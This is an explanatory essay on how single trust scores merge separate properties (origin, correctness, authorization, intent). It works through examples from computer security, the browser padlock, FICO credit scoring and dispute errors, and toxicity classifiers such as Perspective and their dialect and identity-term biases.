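# Why one trust score for separate properties misleads AI oversight

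## Origin, correctness, authorization and intent, and what one score does to them

A trust score is a number that people use to decide how far to rely on something, such as a borrower, a website, a message or the output of a computer program. People who oversee artificial intelligence work with many such numbers. During training, a program called a reward model scores an AI model's answers, and the training adjusts the AI model to raise those scores. Online platforms score comments for toxicity. Some AI systems attach a confidence value to an answer, and outside organisations publish safety grades for the companies that build AI systems. A single number is convenient because a person or a program can compare it with a cut-off and act immediately. But the number often stands for several properties, which can fail separately.

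Four properties come up often. Origin is who or what a message, record or output really came from. Correctness is whether a claim is true or a piece of work does what it should. Authorization is whether the party asking or acting has permission for the specific action. Intent is what the person or system behind a request or action is trying to achieve.

Even in an ordinary email, a request can have the right origin, content and intent but lack authorization. Suppose an accounts clerk receives a message from a colleague in the design department, asking the clerk to pay a printer's invoice for £8,400 by Friday. The colleague really did send it. The printer did the work, the amount and bank details are right, and the colleague only wants the supplier to be paid on time. But only the finance director and her deputy may order payments, so the clerk should not pay.

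Small changes to the story make any of the other properties fail alone. If the deputy writes from the director's account to save time, the name on the message is false, but the deputy is authorized to order the payment, the invoice is correct and nobody means harm. If the director writes the email herself and mistakenly types £84,000, only correctness fails. Bad intent is the hardest failure to see, because the director might order an accurate payment that she is authorized to make in return for a private commission from the printer, and her email would look exactly like an honest one.

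The properties can fail separately, but they are still related. A forged sender's name is some evidence of bad intent, and looking up a person's permissions requires first knowing who the person is.

### Two older separations

Computer security has distinguished origin from authorization for decades. Butler Lampson's *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (1990) defines authentication as determining who is responsible for a request or statement, and authorization as determining whether to trust that party for a given purpose, such as setting a loan rate or launching a rocket. His later *Computer Security in the Real World* phrases authentication as the question "Who said that?", and a correct answer doesn't establish whether that party has permission. Permissions are also narrow. Lampson's 2006 slides, *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, break each access rule into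 a party, an operation and an object. One sample rule allows Jones to pay invoice 432 from account Q34, so it doesn't give Jones the right to pay invoice 433.

The 1990 text also separates both ideas from correctness. Lampson defines integrity as keeping resources in a valid and intended state, and he warns that it differs from accuracy, which depends on someone selecting and entering the right information. His example is a purchasing system that requires separate sign-offs for ordering, receiving and payment, and lets no one give more than one of them. A fraud then needs at least two people with bad intent, though the system does not measure anyone's intent.

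Research on trust between people arrived at a different division. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that people judge someone's trustworthiness by ability (skill in the relevant domain), benevolence (goodwill toward the person doing the trusting) and integrity (adherence to principles that person accepts). Ratings of the three tend to rise and fall together, so in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007) Colquitt, Scott and LePine pooled 132 independent samples to test whether each has a separate relationship with trust. Taken singly, the three had almost the same correlation with trust (0.67, 0.63 and 0.62 after a correction for unreliable measurement). When analyzed together, along with a person's general readiness to trust, each kept a relationship of its own, with coefficients of 0.39 for ability, 0.26 for benevolence and 0.15 for integrity. Colquitt and colleagues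 pointed out that an earlier review had often counted mixtures of trust and its grounds as "trust", which made the separate contributions hard to estimate.

The result shows that the parts are distinct, but in everyday work they are correlated closely enough that a merged score will often look fine. Ability is close to correctness, and benevolence is close to intent. The model has no counterpart to permission, so the colleague in the design department could get top scores on all three parts and still lack permission.

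The word "integrity" is used for different properties, which makes them easy to merge. Lampson's use of it excludes accuracy, and the trust researchers use it to describe a person's character. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer use it both for information that is accurate, unaltered and consistent and for the use of information within the limits people expect. Their example of a breach is a smart speaker that records family conversations and uses them to build advertising profiles. The recordings may still be accurate, so an auditor who reported that the speaker's data "has integrity" would need to specify which meaning they intended.

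### Three ways of merging

Properties can disappear into one judgment in a mixed label, in a composite score, or by over-reading.

A mixed label records a single judgment but not the several reasons behind it. A person who compares two AI answers and marks "response A is better" may have preferred A because it was true, because it was polite, or because B offered to do something it wasn't authorized to do. If the person doesn't record the reason, no later calculation can recover it from the label.

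A composite score combines separately measured components into one number using a stated rule. Anyone who kept the component measurements can go back to them or combine them using a different rule.

Even a score that measures only one property, perhaps very well, can mislead if the reader takes it as evidence of another. Better measurement will not fix this, because the error is in how the reader interprets the score.

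### The browser padlock

For almost thirty years, web browsers displayed a padlock beside a site's address when the connection used HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browser and website so that nobody on the network in between can read or alter it. In 2016, Felt, Reeder and colleagues distinguished the security of a connection from the trustworthiness of a website in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, and noted that a site with valid HTTPS could be malicious. In the terms used here, the padlock was evidence of origin in the narrow sense that the page came unaltered from the address in the bar, but not evidence that the people running the site were honest.

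Most users thought the browser padlock meant more than a secure connection. In *It builds trust with the customers*, three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, surveyed 1,880 adult Chrome users in the United States, who looked at a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. Asked what the padlock meant, 74% ticked "the website is secure", 70% ticked that the connection was secure, and 51% thought it was safe to enter data. Only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing more. The most common mistake, made by 59%, was to expect other protections as well as a secure connection, while 30% expected only other protections.

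Among people who mentioned the padlock unprompted, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Because these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. The researchers did randomly assign the icon, and showed everyone the same shop. With the padlock, 74% of respondents said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 53% with a neutral icon and 50% with no icon.

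Respondents then saw a more detailed panel, which included the statement that the connection was secure. Of those who had noticed that the padlock was missing, 78% now said they would probably continue, up from about a fifth. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues took this as a reason to explain connection security in such panels, which have room for text. But the panel contained nothing about the shop's honesty, so people may have read too much into a precise sentence, much as they had with the icon.

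It is less clear how much harm the padlock did. The shop in the survey was legitimate, and the researchers suspected that people who are really shopping think about the icon less than people answering questions about trust. Only 44% mentioned the padlock even when it was visible. Earlier experiments they review had mixed results. In one, participants were more likely to click phishing links or type passwords into phishing sites (fake sites built to steal them) when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. In another, every participant logged in to a bank even though those signs were missing.

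It once made some sense to read the padlock as a sign of an honest site because, according to Felt and colleagues, a valid HTTPS certificate was too much trouble for a typical phishing site to obtain. The security company PhishLabs found HTTPS on nearly a quarter of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017, up from less than 3% a year earlier. The share had reached half by November 2018, according to Krebs on Security's *Half of all Phishing Sites Now Have the Padlock* (2018). The slides for *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) cite a PhishLabs figure of 82.7% of phishing attacks using certificates in early 2021. The padlock's technical meaning stayed the same, but it no longer correlated with honest sites. The public's trust helped to destroy that correlation by giving criminals a reason to get certificates. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure'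 Websites In Phishing Campaigns* made this point and conceded that security training had taught people to look for the lock.

Chrome's developers tried to fix the lock icon before retiring it. In 2021 Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark of the Chrome team wrote that users often took the lock for a sign of a trustworthy site "when in fact it's only the connection that's secure", and announced an experiment with a neutral replacement. They added that only 11% of participants in a recent study could correctly identify the icon's meaning, which sounds worse than the survey figures, where 70% ticked the right answer among others. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced the lock's retirement in May 2023. The reasons, quoted at length in Search Engine Journal's *Chrome HTTPS Lock Icon Is Going Away*, were that a 2016 redesign had not corrected the misunderstanding, that nearly all phishing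 sites now displayed the lock, and that HTTPS had become the norm. The replacement, a pair of sliders called the tune icon, "does not imply 'trustworthy'" and looks more clickable.

Chrome dropped its reassuring mark, which was easy to read too much into, and kept its warning for insecure connections, which carries much less of that risk. When Felt and colleagues tested Microsoft's Edge browser in 2016, it changed its security indicator whenever a separate check flagged a site as phishing or malware. Edge still used one icon for two properties, but a secure connection could no longer offset a phishing or malware flag.

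### What the arithmetic does

Whether a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another depends on the rule that combines them. Suppose a system rates every payment request from 0 to 1 on origin, correctness, authorization and intent. In this invented example, the email from the design department gets (0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.90), in that order. A second email, with middling evidence on all four properties, gets (0.70, 0.70, 0.75, 0.70).

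A weighted sum multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results. With four equal weights of 0.25 it is the plain average, and both emails have the same total:

(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.90) / 4 = 2.85 / 4 = 0.7125

(0.70 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.70) / 4 = 2.85 / 4 = 0.7125

The unauthorized email scores 0.65 lower than the other on authorization, but 0.25 higher on origin and 0.20 higher on each of correctness and intent, so the two emails have the same average. This is compensation, where a high value on one component makes up for a low value on another. Most systems then apply a threshold, a cut-off above which they allow the request. No threshold on the average can separate these two emails. A threshold of 0.70 lets both through, and a threshold of 0.72 stops both.

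Other rules can.

| Rule | Unauthorized email | Middling email |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.7125 | 0.7125 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.077 | 0.257 |
| Gate: authorization of at least 0.50, then the average | refused | 0.7125 |

Using the lowest component score as the overall score prevents high scores from making up for a low one, but it ignores all the other components. An email with perfect marks on everything except a 0.70 for intent scores no better than the middling email, and a single bad measurement can give a good request a low score.

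A low value in any component sharply lowers the product, but a higher value elsewhere can still compensate, since doubling one component cancels the halving of another. Multiplying also lowers the scores of good requests. Four values of 0.90 multiply to 0.656, so a very good request would now fail a threshold that suited the average. If the values were probabilities and the properties were independent, the product would be the probability that all four hold. The middling email would then have about one chance in four of being sound in every respect, which is hard to guess from 0.7125 or 0.70. Real properties are seldom independent, so the figure is at best a rough guide.

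A gate is a rule under which good results on other components cannot make up for failure on one. Gates suit authorization well because permission is usually on record, so "10% permitted" describes the assessor's uncertainty more than the actual permission. They work less well for properties that vary by degree, because someone has to choose a threshold, and a request scoring 0.49 is then treated differently from one scoring 0.51. Not every property needs a gate in every setting. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that no single dimension of trustworthiness is both necessary and sufficient, and that lacking one does not always make a system untrustworthy.

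A designer could keep the sum and give authorization more weight, but this works only up to a point. If authorization has weight *w*, a request with no authorization and perfect marks elsewhere scores 1 − *w*, so a threshold *t* stops it only when *w* is greater than 1 − *t*. With a threshold of 0.70, authorization needs a weight above 0.30. Up to three components can each have that much weight, but not all four, because the weights would then add up to more than 1.

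An overseer also cannot recover the four component scores from their average. If the average is 0.7125, authorization could be 0 with the other three averaging 0.95, or 1 with the others averaging about 0.62. Publishing the weights does not help, since that still leaves one equation with four unknowns. Very high averages are more informative. If four components average *s*, none can be lower than 4*s* − 3, so an average of 0.90 means each is at least 0.60. At an average of 0.75 or below, any one component could be 0.

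### Where the reduction happens

Reducing the four properties to a single answer is not in itself a mistake, since the clerk must either pay the invoice or not. In Lampson's model of access control, every request passes through a guard, a small program that uses authentication and authorization information to allow or refuse it. If each of the four properties could only pass or fail, any guard would have to sort sixteen possible combinations into those two answers. There is also a respectable statistical case for simple sums, at least when the components are noisy measurements of much the same thing.

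Systems differ in where the reduction happens and what rule it follows. Lampson's guard receives its two kinds of information separately, combines them at the last step, and records its decisions in an audit log so that people can later work out what happened and why. With the padlock, the reduction happened in the user's head, where the icon's designers could not control it. With a mixed label, it happens before anyone records anything.

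## Credit scores

Lenders use consumer credit scores to compare how likely people are to fall seriously behind on a debt. The best known in the United States is the FICO Score, which generally runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for lower risk. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank regulator's manual for examiners whose text dates from 2007, describes FICO Scores as ranking people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months. Few trust scores have such a definite outcome, since anyone who holds the records can count who fell behind after two years.

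### From payment records to points

Credit scores are calculated from credit reports. Three private companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep these reports on most American adults, using information from lenders, debt collectors and courts. FICO (2026) gives the approximate importance of five kinds of information: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), mix of credit types (10%) and new credit (10%). The importance of any one item depends on the rest of the report, so these percentages are not fixed weights in a simple sum. The score does not use income, savings, employment, address, age or race. The report includes a name, a Social Security number and other identifying details only to match it to a person.

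FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that analysts build the score from two snapshots of the same people's credit files, taken 24 months apart. They use the later snapshot to classify each person as a good or bad payer, then fit a model that predicts this classification from the earlier snapshot.

The model's output is a set of odds, meaning the number of good payers expected for each bad one, and a scaling rule turns the odds into points. In an example from the trade site DZone, 600 points stand for odds of 50 to 1, and every further 20 points double the odds:

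score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds / 50)

A score of 620 then means odds of 100 to 1, and 580 means 25 to 1. Adding the same number of points always multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the drop in risk depends on the starting score. Going from 580 to 600 cuts the expected share of bad payers from 3.8% to 2.0%, while going from 620 to 640 cuts it from 1.0% to 0.5%.

FICO keeps its own points table confidential, but *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), a paper about the scope of the EU's AI Act, includes two complete scorecards built from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both use the 20-point rule, and the outcome is a payment at least 90 days late within two years. This is the one whose cut-offs the researchers chose by hand:

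| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Ever 90 or more days late | never 6; at least once −35 |
| Times 60–89 days late, past two years | none 3; one or more −25 |
| Times 30–59 days late, past two years | none 8; one −14; two or more −29 |
| Share of card and personal credit limits in use | up to 10%: 26; to 30%: 16; to 60%: 0; to 90%: −15; above: −27 |
| Monthly income | up to 3,000: −3; to 5,000: −2; to 7,000: 0; to 10,000: 2; above: 5; missing: 2 |
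| Number of property loans | none −3; one or two 3; three −1; four or more −8 |

Borrowers who later defaulted were ten times as likely as the others to have an earlier 90-day delinquency on file. The natural logarithm of one tenth is about −2.3, which on this scale would be −66 points if the delinquency were the only thing the lender knew. The fitted model uses −35 instead because the other rows contain some of the same information.

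Compared with a clean record, one old delinquency lowers the score by 41 points and divides the estimated odds of repayment by about four. Using less than a tenth of one's credit limits, instead of between 60% and 90%, raises the score by 41 points, which exactly offsets the delinquency. Points are based only on past correlations, so a borrower with no income on file gets 2 points, while one who reports 6,000 a month gets none.

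### Checking scores against what happened

Bank examiners can test a scoring system by comparing delinquency rates across score intervals. If the system works, the rate rises as scores fall. A common measure of this ability to rank borrowers is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen good payer outscores a randomly chosen bad one. Random scores would give 0.5. The scorecard above reaches 0.85 on borrowers held back for testing.

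Ranking borrowers correctly is easier than estimating each one's risk. FICO makes this distinction in a post about "FICO drift", the complaint that a given score no longer means what it did. The company defends the score as a ranking of borrowers at one point in time and says it does not correspond to a fixed probability of repayment. The odds of repayment at each score rose early in the pandemic, when government support and payment holidays kept defaults low, and later moved back. Odds also differ between lenders. The FDIC gives the example of a credit bureau's chart that predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, when a bank is seeing five in 20. The bank can adjust its chart only because it has both the predicted and the actual rate.

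Checks of credit scores are incomplete because nobody observes how rejected applicants would have repaid, so modelers rely on assumptions. FICO found that among people whose files held only debts in collection or adverse public records, just 18.8% went on to build enough of a repayment record to classify. Those few had probably satisfied a lender in some other way, such as by proving a substantial income, so they were a poor guide to how the rest would have repaid.

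### What "bad payer" merges

A credit score combines several inputs into one number, and the outcome it predicts groups cases with different causes. FICO's glossary defines default as a borrower being "unable or unwilling" to repay, which covers two different causes, and a missed payment can have others. A patient may withhold payment because she thinks the hospital overcharged her, or the debt may belong to someone else.

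Economists have argued for decades about how many mortgage defaults come from unwillingness to pay. A borrower whose home is worth less than the loan may gain by walking away even if she can afford the payments. Earlier studies estimated that such strategic defaults made up 30% to 70% of defaults in the Great Recession. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, put them at 6% at most.

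Earlier researchers had poor data on borrowers' lives and often used the regional unemployment rate instead, so a borrower who had lost her job in a prosperous region could look as if she had chosen to default. Ganong and Noel linked mortgage records to bank accounts for 3.2 million borrowers. They still couldn't observe every illness or divorce, so they used a comparison group of homeowners who had missed three payments but were not underwater. These homeowners had no strategic motive to default, so Ganong and Noel assume that some adverse event was the cause. Their income fell sharply in the months before default, and the income of underwater defaulters fell almost exactly as much. If the underwater defaulters had been walking away by choice, their income should have looked like that of underwater borrowers who kept paying.

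Ganong and Noel also estimated how much negative equity itself raises default, and used this to divide the underwater defaults into three groups. An adverse event alone was enough to cause 70% of them, 24% required both the event and negative equity, and the remaining 6% were strategic. They estimated that removing all negative equity would prevent 30% of these defaults, while removing the adverse events would prevent 94%.

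The figures come from one bank's mortgage customers, mostly in the years after the 2008 crisis, and people who default on a mortgage can lose their home. Credit cards may well be different. The FDIC's manual warns that in hard times people may pay secured debts first and credit cards last, which is partly a choice and partly not. The cause of missed payments may not matter much to a lender setting an interest rate. It matters a great deal to a lender deciding whether to reduce a struggling borrower's debt or postpone the payments, and the label "bad payer" doesn't help with that decision.

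### Debts that belong to someone else

The most careful evidence on wrong entries comes from a study that Congress ordered from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes how 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports from all three bureaus with a trained helper. The study invited a disproportionate number of people with low scores, who were less likely to respond. If a participant found a possible error that could affect a score, the helper drafted a dispute letter, and the participant sent it to the bureau as any other customer would. FICO then rescored the corrected file.

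Of the participants, 262 (26%) alleged at least one error of this kind, and 206 (21%) got at least one report changed. These changes affected the scores of 129 people (13%), raising 120 and lowering nine. Most of these scores moved by less than 20 points. The increase moved 52 people (5%) into a better risk tier, where a lender might have offered them a cheaper car loan. According to the FTC's announcement, about one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

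Neither the bureau's decision nor the consumer's opinion proves that an entry was wrong. The study counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the entry, and bureaus refused some requests for changes. A year later, interviewers reached 121 people with unresolved disputes. Of these, 37 accepted that the bureau had been right and 84 still thought at least one entry was wrong. The data are also from 2011, and the bureaus have since changed how they handle disputes.

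In over 80% of the disputes about collections (debts passed to a collector), the consumer said the debt was not theirs. This is a failure of origin, because the entry may record a real unpaid bill with the right amount and date but be attached to the wrong person. One cause is the way bureaus match records to people. Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, so a bureau will accept a record whose number doesn't match if the name, address and other details match well enough. Here too, the details that match compensate for the one that doesn't, before any scoring begins.

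For one man in the study, removing a disputed $487 collection raised his score from 576 to 607. The debt later reappeared as $817, and his score fell back to 576. He still said the debt wasn't his, but he had given up disputing it. On the 20-point scale used above, a 31-point rise would correspond to nearly triple the odds of repayment, though his willingness and ability to pay had presumably not changed either time.

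Changes in reporting policy can also move scores. In FICO's 2025 figures, the average score of the youngest adults fell by three points, the largest fall for any age group since 2020. FICO mentions the return of student loan delinquencies to credit reports as one of the pressures on this group.

### The same score with different amounts of evidence

Two people can have the same score even if one has twenty years of records and the other has a single credit card. Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the consequences in *How Costly is Noise?*, using the anonymized credit files of 50 million consumers and VantageScore 3.0, a competitor to FICO's score. To include rejected mortgage applicants, they checked whether those applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Measured by AUC, the score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

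Blattner and Nelson found that differences in the contents of credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of the gap between groups. Fitting the model to the majority was a smaller problem. Training separate models for each group, or giving disadvantaged groups more influence over a shared model, helped little, even with advanced machine learning and hundreds of variables. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 3* describes a similar weakness in files with no recent entries, where the same difference in score corresponds to a smaller difference in risk.

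Blattner and Nelson also built a model of mortgage lending to estimate what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. In the simulation, disparities in approval rates shrank by up to half, though nobody has tested this in an experiment. The result suggests that a score should come with some measure of how much evidence it rests on, because a lender who sees only the number will treat a score based on little credit history the same as one based on a lot.

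FICO says its scores are not unfair to minorities, and it notes in its list of questions that the formula leaves out race. A formula can ignore race and still be less accurate for people whose credit files contain less information.

### What lenders check separately

Lenders use other measures alongside the credit score. The FDIC's manual lists separate scores for fraud, bankruptcy, the likelihood of collecting an overdue payment and the revenue a customer will bring in. FICO Scores don't include income, so lenders ask for it on the application and consider it separately. They also check for fraud separately, because a good score can't prove that the applicant is the person in the credit file.

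Some banks place two scores on a grid, commonly one from the credit bureau and one from the application form, each with its own cut-off. The bank accepts applicants who pass both cut-offs and rejects those who fail both. For applicants who pass only one, the bank can look up how earlier customers with the same combination of scores turned out and decide which combinations to approve. Adding the two scores together would hide which combination an applicant had.

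Under the manual, examiners should also expect a bank to use each model only for what it was built to predict, or to test it again before using it for anything else. Even within lending, credit scores that are good at predicting whether someone will default are generally poor at predicting how much the bank will lose.

### Credit data in insurance and hiring

Landlords, employers and car insurers also use credit records to decide who gets a flat, a job or an affordable policy. Each of these uses reads too much into the records unless someone has checked that they predict the new outcome.

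Car insurers mostly use credit-based insurance scores, which are fitted to insurance claims instead of missed payments. In a 2007 report to Congress, the FTC found that these scores do predict how many claims drivers make and how much the claims cost, but it could not determine why. People who manage money carefully might also drive carefully, or people short of cash might claim for small losses that others would pay for out of pocket. An insurer can set a profitable price without knowing which is true. But if a customer took her high premium as a judgment of her driving, or the insurer described it to her that way, they would be claiming more than the evidence shows.

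The case for using credit scores in hiring is weaker. Blattner and Nelson include hiring among the uses of credit scores, though FICO says that employers who check applicants receive the credit report without a FICO Score. The report lists debts and late payments, but employers have no tested rule for predicting job performance from them. In *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, Bernerth, Taylor, Walker and Whitman (2012) compared employees' actual FICO Scores with supervisors' ratings. Supervisors rated employees with higher scores as somewhat better at their tasks and more helpful to colleagues. The scores did not predict misconduct at work, which many employers hope to screen out.

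Some American states restricted employers' credit checks, partly to help Black applicants, but Bartik and Nelson's *Deleting a Signal* (2020) found that Black job-seekers became less likely to find work after the bans. Bartik and Nelson think employers lost information that had helped some of these applicants and relied on worse information instead. Removing an imperfect measure can therefore do harm if its replacement is less accurate. This is a reason to test credit data against job performance, but not to treat a late payment as evidence of dishonesty.

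### Reasons for a refusal

American law requires lenders to explain, at least partly, the score behind a refusal of credit. According to FTC testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, when a credit report contributes to a refusal of credit or a job, the applicant must receive a notice explaining how to get a free copy of the report and dispute it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also gives applicants a right to the specific reasons for a refusal of credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't meet this requirement by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argued in a 2022 circular that lenders who use complex algorithms must give the same specific reasons. The circular is only guidance, which the agency can withdraw, but only Congress can remove the requirement from the Act.

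Do the reasons tell an applicant what to change? The published scorecard makes it possible to try. Take an invented applicant who was once 90 days late, uses 95% of her credit limits, earns 4,500 a month and has no property loan, and suppose she falls 30 points short of the lender's cut-off. Ranked by the points she lost against the best possible result, her reasons are:

- share of credit limits in use (53 points)
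- a past serious delinquency (41 points)
- income (7 points)
- number of property loans (6 points)

The top reason is useful, but it doesn't include a target. If she pays her balances down to 40% of her limits, she gains 27 points, three too few, and the lender refuses her again. At 30% she gains 43 and passes. If the delinquency is hers, she can do nothing about it, because this scorecard counts late payments of that length forever. Doubling her income would add 4 points. To act on the last reason, she would have to apply for a mortgage to qualify for a credit card.

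If the delinquency belongs to someone else, though, getting it removed adds 41 points to her score, and she passes without paying anything off. The notice would list the same reason in either case, because its reasons come from the score's inputs, which don't include the cause of the missed payment. The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

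Disputing the entry may not produce an explanation either. Of the 121 people the FTC interviewed about unresolved disputes, 49 said the bureau had never told them the result. Of the 56 who remembered a notice, about half did not remember it including a reason.

European law addresses the problem through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German woman whom a lender had refused asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, so the GDPR's restrictions on such decisions apply to the agency.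 Otherwise the duty to explain the score would have fallen only on the lender, which did not know how the agency had calculated it.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated credit assessment must contain, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of such an assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

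The applicant above would then be told that she would pass if she used 30% of her credit limits and fail if she used 40%, which the American list doesn't tell her. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

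## Toxicity and abuse classifiers on online platforms

A classifier is a program that sorts an input into classes, usually by giving it a score and comparing the score with a threshold. The makers of toxicity classifiers use human opinion to check decisions, because no later event shows whether a website was right to hide a comment. A lender, by contrast, can wait two years and count who fell behind. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 as a free service. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day.

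### From raters' answers to a hidden comment

Jigsaw paid crowd workers to judge comments, including some from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. It asked them whether each comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and whether it would probably drive them out of the conversation (Vasserman, *Conversation—AI*, Jigsaw slides). The early raters answered on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", according to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021). At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it.

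Later raters only said whether a comment was toxic. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a software company's copy of Perspective's documentation, three to ten people rated each comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic. If six out of ten did, the label was 0.6. Jigsaw then trained a model to predict the label from the text.

The website chooses the threshold. The default in the commenting software Talk is 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Someone whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if the new version also scores above 0.8, it goes to a human moderator. Jigsaw advised its customers to keep people involved in this way and not to use the scores to judge a commenter's character.

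What does a score of 0.8 mean? Perspective's documentation treats 0.9 as meaning that nine out of ten people would find the comment toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, which no real website resembles. Suppose that 0.8 were an accurate probability under that even split, so the odds that the comment is toxic are 4 to 1. In one of Jigsaw's test sets of Wikipedia comments, only 9.6% were toxic. There the odds would be

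4 × (0.096 / 0.904) ≈ 0.42

or a probability of about 30%. On either reading the score is not a measure of severity. A mild insult that every rater recognizes can outscore a veiled threat that half of them miss.

The score's meaning also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic.

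### What "toxic" merges

A rater who labels a comment toxic may be reacting to its wording, the person or group it targets, the harm it could do, or the hostile intent she thinks is behind it. These don't always occur together in ordinary conversation. Friends swear at each other affectionately, and a polite sentence can argue that an ethnic group should leave the country. Someone who quotes a threat to report it repeats the threatening words without the intent.

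The label "toxic" mixes separate properties, and Jigsaw's rating instructions made this worse. Jigsaw's published definition described a comment that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions accepted either one. Two raters could call the same comment toxic for different reasons, and a label of 0.6 doesn't show how many raters had each reason. Neither the definition nor the instructions covered the commenter's intent.

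The share also depends on who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that, other things equal, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic. People who regularly saw others being attacked online had lower odds, perhaps because they had got used to it. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which casts doubt on the assumption that toxic comments drive people away.

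### African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) presented the best-known evidence that raters confuse wording with offensiveness. They examined two widely used collections of labeled tweets, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. From each tweet's vocabulary, they estimated how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

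Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). This can happen when so few AAE tweets are labeled inoffensive that mistakes on them hardly affect overall accuracy. Anyone who compared only the accuracy figures would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

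Perspective had a similar problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, a score of 95%.

To test whether missing information was part of the cause, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of raters saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Each group gave five ratings per tweet. Raters who saw only the text judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings, compared with 33.1% for the group shown the dialect and 30.1% for the group prompted about race. The race prompt also reduced the share of ratings in which the raters themselves took offense, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

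Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment can't establish which ratings were right. But it does show that the text alone lacked information that changed people's judgment. Better ratings would not entirely solve this, because a classifier that receives only the text has to give the same sentence the same score whoever wrote it.

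### Words for groups of people

Jigsaw's own researchers found a different confusion, between mentioning a group and attacking it. An early model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the 127,820 Wikipedia comments in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

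0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

In this data, the word "gay" was a good predictor of toxicity because people often used it in insults. The model applied the same association to a film festival announcement in Vasserman's slides, giving "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82.

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and added to the training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected terms harmlessly. They tested the retrained model on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am gay" and "I hate all [group name]". The total difference in false-alarm rates between terms fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages instead increased it slightly, so the improvement did not come just from having more data. The model's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones barely changed.

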